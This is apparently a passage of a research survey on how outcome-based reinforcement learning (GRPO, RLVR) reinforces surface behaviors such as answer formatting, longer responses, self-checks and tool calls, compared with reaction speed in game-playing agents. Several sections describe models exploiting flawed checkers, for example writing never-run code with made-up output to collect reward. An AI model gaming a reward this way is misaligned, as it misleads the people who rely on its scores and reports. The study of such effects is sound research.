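# Surface behaviors that outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces first in language models

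## How outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a language model

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a complete response, a program checks only the final answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes that response more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the method now underlies most open reasoning models. After this training, models solve many more problems. Many also write longer responses, go back over finished work and continue after they have an answer, changes that a reader can see without following the mathematics.

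MATH-500, a standard test set, includes this probability problem: seven islands each hold treasure with probability 1/5, independently of one another. What is the probability that exactly four of them do? A good response notes that there are 35 ways to pick the four islands, multiplies 35 by (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³, and writes 448/15625 inside a "box", a typesetting command that marks the final answer. A program compares the contents of the box with the stored answer and returns a 1, without checking the steps that led to the answer, such as the count of 35. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the words of that response become a little more probable when the problem comes up again.

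This arrangement is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models. "Verifiable" distinguishes it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, trained on people's preferences, supplies the score. In RLVR, a short program scores mathematics by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, and scores code by running it against a set of tests.

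In its simplest form, the training starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, so researchers wrap each problem in a template. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made the method popular, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a template describing a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model continues the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to its own probabilities. Each complete response is called a rollout. Because of the randomness, the same problem yields different rollouts, some right and some wrong, and the model learns from the difference. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every training step, and ran 10,400 steps.

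### Reading the answer and scoring it

The answer extractor is the part of the program that locates the final answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides the check into three string-handling steps, which are extracting a piece of text, normalizing it (by removing spaces, for example) and comparing it with the key. Xin rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms and tested four widely used checkers on them. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. In the default setup of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the expression could be enough to get a correct answer rejected. Models don't produce such variants at the rates Xin did, so these figures are not error rates for any training run.

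*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a smaller count for real output. On 500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one of the 52 cases, the island problem, the model had boxed 0.028672, which equals 448/15625, but the checker required a fraction.

An extractor can also extract something other than the model's final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model that reached its 512-token limit before writing its boxed answer. A fallback rule then extracted an intermediate number from the reasoning, so the model looked broken. With a higher limit and strict extraction, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the base model, a difference within noise.

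The outcome reward is the value the program returns. The simplest version gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both use this rule. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a format reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags and weighted it equally with the accuracy reward. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept that design for a model with a trillion parameters. Each of the two terms in *Ring-Zero* is 0 or 1, so a wrong answer in a correctly formatted response still gets half of the maximum reward.

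A format term is not strictly an outcome reward, since it rewards something other than the result. But a pure correctness reward also rewards format indirectly. Hu and colleagues' extractor reads only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else scores zero. With a separate format term, a model can earn reward for its format even before it has solved a single problem.

### From rewards to advantages

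A reward of 1 says little by itself. On an easy problem every rollout earns it, while on a hard one it is a rare event that the training ought to exploit. Older methods deal with this by training a second network to predict the reward and then crediting the model with the surplus over the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

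A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the island problem, and the checker is the strict one that insists on a fraction.

| What the rollout contains | Boxed answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
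| Counts the 35 arrangements, multiplies, stops | 448/15625 | 1 | +1 |
| Forgets the 35 | 64/78125 | 0 | −1 |
| Same derivation as the top row, then converts to a decimal | 0.028672 | 0 | −1 |
| Reaches the answer, writes "wait, let me double-check", repeats the multiplication | 448/15625 | 1 | +1 |

If half the rollouts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are exactly +1 or −1. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when success is rare. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26. Training then strongly reinforces everything in the correct rollout, whether good or bad.

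The advantages then enter the objective that the training maximizes. In the original form it is

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_it A_i , clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_it ]

averaged over problems. Here o_i is rollout i and |o_i| its length in tokens, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. The ratio ρ_it is the probability that the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, which keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. D_it measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the price of drifting; some teams, Hu and colleagues among them, leave this term out.

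The factor 1/|o_i| averages over the tokens of a rollout, so a 200-token response and a 500-token response have the same total weight, and each token of the longer one has less. Liu and colleagues argue that this penalizes long wrong answers too lightly and so contributes to the growth in length. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes averaging over all the tokens in a group together as the common choice in current software libraries. Tang and colleagues summed over tokens without dividing in their first training stage, then restored 1/|o_i| to control length. In all of these variants, A_i remains a single number for the whole rollout.

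### The same credit for every token

*DeepSeekMath* states that, with outcome supervision, every token of a response takes the response's normalized reward as its advantage. GRPO therefore does not distinguish the tokens that earned the reward from the rest. In the bottom row of the table, the step that finds the 35 arrangements, the phrase "wait, let me double-check", and a second multiplication that changed nothing all get +1. The rollout that boxed a decimal contains the same correct derivation as the top row, but every token of it gets −1 because of how the last line was written.

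It works anyway because training averages over a great many groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact expression for the update from one problem, setting aside clipping, the drift penalty and the length factor. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update equals

σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s₊ is the average direction in parameter space that would make the correct rollouts more likely, and s₋ the same for the incorrect ones. So what counts is the contrast between right and wrong responses. A phrase that turns up equally often in both gets pushed up about as much as down, and over many groups the pushes roughly cancel. A step that really helps turns up more often among the correct rollouts and gains.

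A phrase that doesn't help the model reach the answer can still be more common in correct rollouts. A model might write "let me double-check" mainly on problems where it already has a good answer to check. Training then reinforces the phrase along with the useful steps, and the reward doesn't penalize it as long as it does no harm to the answer.

Other methods assign credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a trained model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage depends only on the scores from its own step onward. This did better than scoring outcomes alone. Hu and colleagues use the older algorithm PPO, whose second network predicts the reward at every token, so tokens in one response can receive different advantages. Credit in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is coarse partly because DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for either steps or outcomes.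 Its researchers had seen models in large training runs raise such scores without doing the task better, and a program that compares final answers seemed harder to exploit.

Under Bay and Yearick's formula, the rewards don't change the model when the rollouts in a group are all wrong (k = 0) or all right (k = G), because σ is then zero. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate and eight rollouts, that is about two groups in three. Using measured solve rates for some 215,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of all groups of eight give no signal. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that, at the start of training, there is no signal to improve a base model that can't produce even one correct rollout. Outcome-based training can therefore only strengthen behavior that the model already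 produces occasionally.

A format term solves this problem, but only for format. Suppose four rollouts all have the wrong answer but one of them uses the tags. If only correctness is rewarded, all four get 0 and the group provides no training signal. With the format term, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The tagged rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7, which makes every token in it more likely, including those in its wrong reasoning.

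### Where tool calls come in

Many models can also call tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, so a rollout can contain both the model's writing and tool results. The model writes some reasoning and a request, the software around it runs the tool and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the inserted results influence what the model writes next but contribute nothing to the update, since the model didn't write them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise masks retrieved documents out of the calculation.

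The model writes the tool call itself, so the call receives the rollout's advantage like any other text the model generates. If the model sends 35 × 64 / 78125 to an interpreter and then boxes the right fraction, training reinforces the call, whether or not the model could have done the calculation unaided. *CoBRA* (2026) identifies this as a gap in standard outcome-based training, which can raise accuracy without measuring whether a call was useful. Measuring that requires a comparison with rollouts for the same problem that don't use the tool.

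### Five behaviors to explain

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Over the same run, its responses grew steadily longer and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. These changes in its responses may not have contributed to the higher score, because under the mechanics described above, a behavior can be reinforced when the answer is correct even if it did not help produce that answer.

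Five behaviors need explaining. Models learn to put the answer where the extractor reads it, and their responses often get longer. They insert self-checks, passages that re-examine an earlier step or answer. They overthink, continuing to reason after it has stopped improving the answer. They also overuse tools, calling them when they could answer without help or when the call adds no information. A script can detect visible signs of these behaviors, such as tags, token counts, stock phrases and tool calls, without assessing whether the reasoning is sound. Judgment is much harder to measure. It includes choosing an approach that suits the problem and knowing when to check, when to stop and when to call a tool. For each behavior, the questions are how early it appears, how much of the accuracy gain it accounts for, and whether it earns easy reward before the model develops judgment, as fast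 reactions do for an agent learning a video game.

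## What game agents learn first, and what reaction speed does for them

The comparison with video games assumes that an agent rewarded for winning benefits from speed and precision before it benefits from strategy. An agent is a program that reads the state of a game and chooses the inputs. Speed is how soon it responds to a change in the game, precision is how accurately it aims or times an input, and strategy is its choice of what to pursue over a longer period, such as when to fight and when to retreat. The assumption is plausible because a quick, accurate hit helps within moments and under almost any plan, while a good plan may take minutes to help and does so only if the agent can carry it out.

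Four conditions follow from this. A behavior plays the part of reaction speed if

- it comes early, meaning that it becomes common before the agent shows judgment on the same kind of task;
- it pays by itself, meaning that it raises the reward even when the agent's other choices are no better than before;
- it costs nothing in the reward, meaning that the agent loses no points for using it, however often it does so;
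- it delays or masks judgment, meaning that it slows the learning of judgment, or produces scores that look like the result of judgment when they aren't.

For a game agent, the counterpart of a language model's judgment is strategy.

The conditions that a behavior is learned early and raises reward by itself restate the claim so that it can apply to any behavior. The condition that the reward doesn't penalize the behavior explains why training might push it to excess. Game rewards rarely penalize fast reactions, so researchers who want to limit reaction speed have to change the game, usually by delaying the agent's actions. The counterpart for language models is a penalty on length or tool calls. Without the last condition, the order of learning would be harmless, because an agent that learned to aim in its first week and to plan in its second would end up able to do both.

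To show that an easy gain such as reaction speed delays judgment, researchers would have to train agents with and without that gain and compare when judgment appears. To test whether speed masks weak judgment, they can slow a trained agent's reactions and measure how much its score drops.

### How much speed contributes to winning

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum trained a network to play it in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (2017) by having it play old copies of itself for two weeks. The network gained a point for each knockout and lost one each time it was knocked out, with a small bonus for damage. It then outscored ten ranked professionals at two tournaments, with 65 knockouts to their 36 in total. But it reacted in 33 milliseconds, or two game frames, while people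 need more than 200 milliseconds. Firoiu and colleagues call this the main criticism of their agents. They add that the agent's character, Captain Falcon, is poorly suited to exploiting fast reactions because his attacks take around 250 milliseconds to become active.

They also trained agents whose actions took effect after a delay. These agents were fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten. The researchers suspect that slower reactions were only part of the reason. A delay also puts more time between actions and their rewards, which makes it harder to learn which actions earned them.

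In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) held each of the agent's actions in a queue for a fixed number of steps before sending it to the game. They trained agents on six Atari games with delays from zero to 333 ms. Longer delays clearly lowered scores on five of the games, and the results on the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man, were mixed. They also trained agents on Melee for a day against the game's built-in opponent, and the agents with longer delays learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards.

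So standard training methods depend heavily on immediate reactions. But a delay also makes the learning problem itself harder, so the undelayed agents didn't necessarily owe their scores to being faster than people. With a delay, the agent has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't seen yet, in which its character may be jumping, stunned or halfway through an attack. To choose well, it must account for every action it has already chosen that hasn't yet been carried out. This multiplies the number of possible situations by |A|^d, where |A| is the number of available actions and d is the delay in steps. With the 54 actions of the 2017 Melee agent and a delay of five steps, the factor is about 460 million.

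As a remedy, Firoiu and colleagues added a network that starts from the current state, applies the queued actions one by one, and predicts the state in which the new action will take effect. The agent acts on that prediction. They tested the agent against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK, who ranked 41st internationally.

| Agent | Delay | Training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without predictive model | 200 ms | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
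| With predictive model | 200 ms | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| With predictive model | 233 ms | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

At the same delay, the agent with the predictive model did better after less than half the training. A handful of games against one player is weak evidence, but matches between agents supported the result. An agent that predicted across its whole delay won by a wide margin against both one that predicted across half of it and one that didn't predict at all.

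Speed seems to contribute less in games that depend more on teamwork and long plans. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other's base and carry it home, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their own base. The agents won more often than strong human players. On average, the agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 ms, compared with 559 ms for people, and 80% of the agents' tags hit, compared with 48% for people.

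Jaderberg and colleagues then lowered the trained agents' tagging accuracy by discarding some of their tags at random, without retraining them. The agents' win rate against scripted bots of medium skill fell from 100% to 90% as tagging accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. With roughly human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did against the same bots, though their average lead in captured flags was similar to people's.

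They used the same method to slow the agents down. The agents' win rate didn't change when their average time to land a successful tag rose to as much as 375 ms, and it was still 85% at 448 ms. But people took 627 ms, so even the slowed agents were much faster than people. The opponents were also medium-strength bots, which an agent can still beat after losing a good deal of skill. However, agents trained with the handicap might have coped with it better.

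Reaction speed seems to have mattered least for OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a game between two teams of five "heroes". In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that the system was beating amateur teams and reacted in 80 ms on average. The next month, OpenAI slowed its reactions to 200 ms and saw no sign that its play changed. The company's explanation was that the system's strength came more from teamwork than reflexes. In August, the slower system won two of three games against a team of players in the 99.95th percentile (OpenAI, 2018).

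OpenAI's remark about unchanged play is an informal observation, not a controlled comparison. Still, the system defeated the world champions in April 2019 with an average reaction time of 217 ms. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives 250 ms as the typical human figure. The system evidently didn't need superhuman reactions to play better than humans, at least in Dota 2.

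### What the agents learned first

An agent may not learn to use speed first, even when speed clearly helps it win. The experiments above mostly measure how much speed contributes to winning, either by taking it away from a finished agent or by training agents under a handicap and comparing their scores. To test whether agents learn to use speed first, researchers could apply the same handicap to copies of one agent saved throughout its training. If agents do learn it first, the early copies should depend on speed for more of their success than the late ones.

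Reaction speed is also an odd example of something learned, because the agent has it from the start. The Melee network responded within two frames both when it was still pressing buttons more or less at random and when it beat professionals. Training can only improve how the agent uses that speed. In Quake, stronger agents generally responded to opponents faster than weaker agents did, though response speed did not differ significantly between strong and average human players. The difference among agents suggests that responding quickly is partly a learned skill, but it doesn't show when in training the skill appears.

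The most direct evidence on order comes from the same Quake agents, and it goes against the claim. At several points in training, Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could read facts about the game from an agent's internal state, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. The classifier could first read facts about the agent's own base, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation.

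The agents' behavior also changed over training in ways unrelated to aim or reflexes. Jaderberg and colleagues divide the run of about 450,000 games into three phases. Early on, the agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often followed their teammate, but later they mostly stopped. Defending the home base became prominent towards the end.

This isn't a clean test of the claim either, because the agents didn't learn from the match result alone. When Jaderberg and colleagues tried that, the agents learned nothing. They instead gave each agent its own reward weights for 13 game events, and an evolutionary process copied and varied the weights of the agents that won more. The weight for picking up the flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. The agents may therefore have learned about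 flags first because picking them up was heavily rewarded early on. A classifier also detects information rather than skill, so an agent could become good at aiming before its internal state held a readable record of who had tagged whom.

OpenAI Five also fits the claim poorly. In June 2018 it could react in 80 ms but was weak at last-hitting, which means landing the final blow on a computer-controlled unit to collect its gold. Last-hitting is largely a matter of timing, and a professional commentator put the system's skill at it at about the median for Dota players. Its choice of objectives, however, matched a common professional strategy of giving up gold in the short term to gain control of the map. The later version could pick the exact frame on which an action took effect, but Berner and colleagues found that it didn't learn to do so.

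OpenAI also described the order in which behaviors appeared. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, the agents were collecting resources and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days they were moving heroes around to gain a local advantage. Coordinated attacks by all five heroes came later still. The order runs from simple to complex, which fits the claim, but it covers only tactics and strategies, not when the agents learned aiming or timing.

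There is some indirect support for the claim in how OpenAI set up the training. Berner and colleagues gave hero i the reward

r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ ρ̄

where ρ_i is the reward that the hero earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over the team, and τ is a setting they call team spirit. At τ = 0 each hero earns only for itself, and at τ = 1 all five share equally. They started at 0.3 and raised the value to 1 over the course of training. A low value early on, they explain, makes the training signal less noisy and gives each hero clearer credit for improving its own mechanical and tactical ability in fights. Individual skill is apparently easier to reward than teamwork, which is close to the reasoning behind the claim. But the researchers built this order into the training, so it can't count as evidence that agents fall into it on their own.

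Most of Five's reward came from events during the game, such as kills and gold. Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded only winning or losing, which is much closer to the outcome reward used for language models. The agent learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though it needed far more training data. Their impression from watching its games was that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. If that impression is right, the agent learned best the skills used closest to the win, whether or not they involved speed. An earlier one-on-one bot trained about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for winning or losing, and reached semi-professional level.

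DeepMind (2019) first trained AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, to imitate human games. AlphaStar learned both basic "micro", the control of individual units, and basic "macro", the management of an economy and an army. This initial agent already beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. Because AlphaStar had some of both skills before it began to learn from rewards, it can't show which one agents learn first from rewards.

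### Whether easy gains hide or hold back judgment

Despite its record against professionals, the Melee agent had at least one serious weakness. A player discovered that if they crouched at the edge of the stage, the network wouldn't attack and would eventually fall off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect the cause was a lack of variety in training, since the network had only faced copies of itself. When they trained networks for six different characters against one another, the problem went away. The agent's speed may have helped conceal the weakness, but it probably didn't cause it.

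The Quake agents had a strategic weakness too. Two professional game testers practiced against them on a single map for six hours and then won consistently. The testers had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own flag runs to avoid them. But they won only 25% of the time when the map changed every game, so the agents' general ability did not come only from fast shooting.

Critics made the accusation of masking most loudly about AlphaStar after it beat two professionals in December 2018, saying it won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) judges the criticism mostly correct, but finds it harder than it looks to establish how much the difference affected the results. DeepMind (2019) reports that a later version, playing on the same maps and under the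 same conditions as people, ranked above 99.8% of active players.

OpenAI Five shows how an advantage other than speed can shape an agent's style. In its early public matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier that kept delivering healing items, so heroes could attack almost without pause. Under the normal rules, wounded heroes would have had to retreat. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the system's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to the extra couriers. OpenAI restored the single courier shortly before two matches against top professionals. OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each match but lost both, one of them to a series of strategic pushes. OpenAI doesn't believe the courier change was responsible for the losses.

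Five's early preference for large group fights is perhaps a better example of an easy gain that delays something more valuable. Berner and colleagues describe this style as risky. Five won in under 20 minutes when the fights went well, but if the other team avoided them, it fell behind on resources and could not recover. With more training, it learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. The early habit may have delayed that skill but didn't prevent it, and group fights depend more on tactics than on speed.

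*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the main paper on AlphaStar, suggests how mechanical skill could hold back strategy. Suppose an agent has learned to build ground units and control them well. If it tries air units, it will handle them badly at first and win less often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. This disadvantage grows as the agent gets better at its current style. The agent is also very unlikely to find by chance the whole sequence of moves that would make the new strategy work.

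That argument addresses why new strategies are hard to discover, but it doesn't measure how long speed delays them. The Melee experiments with delayed actions come closer to testing the effect of speed. An agent that reacts in 33 ms has little need to anticipate, whereas people have to anticipate all the time. The slowed agent without a predictive model lost every game to Professor Pro, even though it received the queue of pending actions and so in principle had the information it needed. Agents with the same delay began to win only after the researchers built in prediction. If fast reactions had been the only obstacle to learning anticipation, slowing the agent down should have been enough.

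## Why an outcome reward might reinforce easy behaviors first

The game experiments don't settle which skills agents learn first, but for language models there is a more specific argument based on how the training works. Training should reinforce a behavior quickly if the base model already produces it sometimes, if responses that contain it earn more reward, and if one change to the model produces it on every prompt. Putting the answer in a box meets all three conditions. A good approach to a geometry problem may meet the first two, but it doesn't meet the third because it does little for a probability problem.

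### Evidence for the premises

The first premise follows from how GRPO compares rollouts. A behavior that occurs in 20% of responses appears at least once in 97% of groups of 16, while one that occurs in 1% of responses appears in only 15% of groups. Training therefore has far fewer chances to reinforce the rarer behavior.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the first two premises with a deliberately flawed checker. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and the checker also rewarded any response containing a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", they learned to write code that was never run, followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with an accurate checker,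 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a phrase t, it is

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

where A* is the advantage that an accurate checker would have assigned. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. If a phrase was common at the start and had a negative C, accuracy collapsed. Phrases with a positive C spread even when they were rare at first, and accuracy stalled below its usual level. Rare phrases with a negative C faded away, although the broken checker would have rewarded them. Starting frequency and correlation with success both mattered, then, but this checker paid for the phrase itself, which an accurate one doesn't do.

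A very rare behavior can also spread quickly if no answer earns a reward without it. In another run, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Almost all correct answers scored zero at first, but one model soon learned to respond in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from a model's internal activity. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They applied the same autoencoder to a small Qwen model at 13 points in its training. Most of the change was in about ten features. Those that grew stronger mainly marked breaks between steps, the edges of formulas, and arithmetic operators.

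Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity, in the same way on every prompt. The share of responses with the required answer tags rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy under strict scoring rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Adding features they had identified as necessary for arithmetic recovered only a small part of the gain, so a fixed change was enough to produce the format but not the reasoning.

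A habit that helps on every training prompt can also appear where it isn't wanted. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* that training on boxed answers usually made a model much worse at using a different format when the prompt asked for one.

### A toy model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 only if it has the right format, which happens with probability f, and the right answer, which happens independently with probability c. The expected reward is then

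R = f·c

Let f and c be logistic functions of two adjustable numbers, so that f = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and c = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). The derivative of f with respect to a is f(1 − f), and similarly for c, which gives

∂R/∂a = f(1 − f)c

∂R/∂b = fc(1 − c)

Gradient training moves each number in proportion to its derivative, so the format number moves (1 − f)/(1 − c) times as fast as the skill number. If the model uses the right format 20% of the time (f = 0.2) and gets the right answer 70% of the time (c = 0.7), the ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

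So far, there is only one skill. Suppose instead that the problems fall into M equally common kinds, each needing its own skill, while the same format habit serves all of them. Every problem now pushes on the format number, but only one in M pushes on any particular skill. The ratio becomes

M(1 − f)/(1 − c)

With ten kinds of problem, it is about 27.

| Chance of correct format, f | Chance of correct answer, c | Separate skills, M | Speed of format relative to one skill |
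|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.97 | 0.70 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.3 |

The order reverses once f exceeds 1 − (1 − c)/M, because the model then has almost no formatting left to learn. A model that already boxes 99% of its answers before reinforcement learning would improve its skills faster than its formatting. The ratio also depends heavily on M, which nobody knows for real problems. The effective M is probably much smaller than the number of topics in a training set, because skills overlap. For example, careful arithmetic helps with both geometry and probability.

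Du and colleagues' model started with a low f, and its training followed the predicted order. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. They later continued training from an apparent plateau for 2,000 steps. By the end, the model used the tags in 98% of its responses, and its accuracy with formatting ignored had risen from 30% to 41%. These results come from one small model that had a lot of format to learn.

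In the toy model, learning the format first would speed up the learning of skills, so the model doesn't support the idea that easy gains delay judgment. Raising f from 0.2 to 1 makes the derivative for skill, fc(1 − c), five times as large, because correct answers no longer go unrewarded for being in the wrong place.

An easy behavior can block further learning if it earns the full reward without a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues produced this effect with a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every response, so accuracy stalled because there were no differences in reward within each group for the model to learn from.

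A separate reward for format comes closer to that situation on hard problems. For a single skill with f = 0.2 and c = 0.05, the reward f·c makes format move slightly more slowly than skill, at a ratio of 0.84. If the model also earns 1 for correct format alone, the reward becomes f·c + f and the ratio rises to about 18. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a similar result for a more general reward, in which the model tends to earn the format reward on problems that it rarely solves but can easily format.

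The argument is much weaker for behaviors that a response doesn't need to score. If a behavior appears with probability h and raises the chance of a correct answer by Δ, its derivative is h(1 − h)Δ. For format, Δ is as large as it can be, since an answer in the wrong format scores zero. A self-check that appears in 5% of responses and raises the success rate by two percentage points has a derivative of about 0.001, compared with 0.112 for format in the first row of the table. A common self-check that helped more would gain faster, but the toy model gives no general reason to expect self-checks, long responses or tool calls to be reinforced before better reasoning.

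### What pretraining supplies

Most of the game agents began by acting more or less at random and had to discover both useful reflexes and useful plans. A base language model has already learned from text that contains worked solutions, code and people checking their work, so reinforcement learning can select among behaviors the model already has instead of building them from nothing. How early a behavior spreads therefore depends partly on how often the base model uses it. A sophisticated method that is common in the pretraining text could spread before a simple one that is rare.

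Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of selection. They sorted models' responses to number puzzles, long arithmetic and hard mathematics problems by reasoning pattern, such as checking after every step or only at the end. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave a model the opening of a response that followed the pattern and had the model complete the response. After reinforcement learning, the models used the more successful patterns more often. The success rate within a pattern sometimes barely changed, most clearly on the number puzzles.

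If RLVR mainly improves how models select an approach, some judgment could improve early along with easy behaviors, because choosing an approach that works is part of judgment. But the models mostly learned a better default for a whole type of task, which is a cruder skill than fitting the approach to each problem.

Chen, Li and Zou also worked out where such training should end. If the success rate p(r) of each pattern r stays fixed, the best policy for a question q is

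π(r | q) = (1/Z) · π_ref(r | q) · exp(p(r)/β)

where π_ref is the probability of the pattern before training, β is the price of drifting from the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a typical β of 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point in success multiplies a pattern's relative odds by e^10, or about 22,000. In the long run the best pattern wins almost completely, however rare it was at first.

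Getting there can take a very long time. Chen, Li and Zou found that, with β set to zero, the best pattern takes over quickly if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every other pattern. If the second-best pattern also beats the model's overall accuracy, training can strengthen both, and the more common one slows the growth of the rarer one. In their example, the second-best pattern starts with a probability of 0.70, the best with 0.05 and the others with 0.25 together. The delay depends on the ratio (0.25 + 0.05)/0.05 = 6, and their bound on the delay grows faster than exponentially as this ratio rises.

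In this case, at least in theory, a fairly good habit delays a better one, much as skill with ground units could keep AlphaStar from learning to use air units. The mathematics treats the model as a lookup table with fixed success rates, so we can't use it to predict how long the delay would last in a real network. But Chen, Li and Zou saw both fast and slow convergence when they trained models on long arithmetic from different starting points.

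*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related problem that arises because the model learns only from responses it samples. When the base model is unlikely to produce a correct solution, training tends to reinforce the model's most confident responses, even if they are wrong. Methods that work on easily solved problems also spread to other problems and can displace the methods the model used on them before.

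Du and colleagues found further evidence that training selects solutions a model can already produce. They took 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards, then sampled the untrained model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, with an average single-attempt success rate of 23.5%, so training had made existing solutions more reliable. The sample is small and the problems are easy, so the result doesn't rule out new abilities on harder problems or in longer training runs.

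### Training on wrong and random rewards

Even a reward with little information might bring out useful habits the base model already has. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. They kept the GRPO setup and the training problems the same and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

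| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer matches the true label | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

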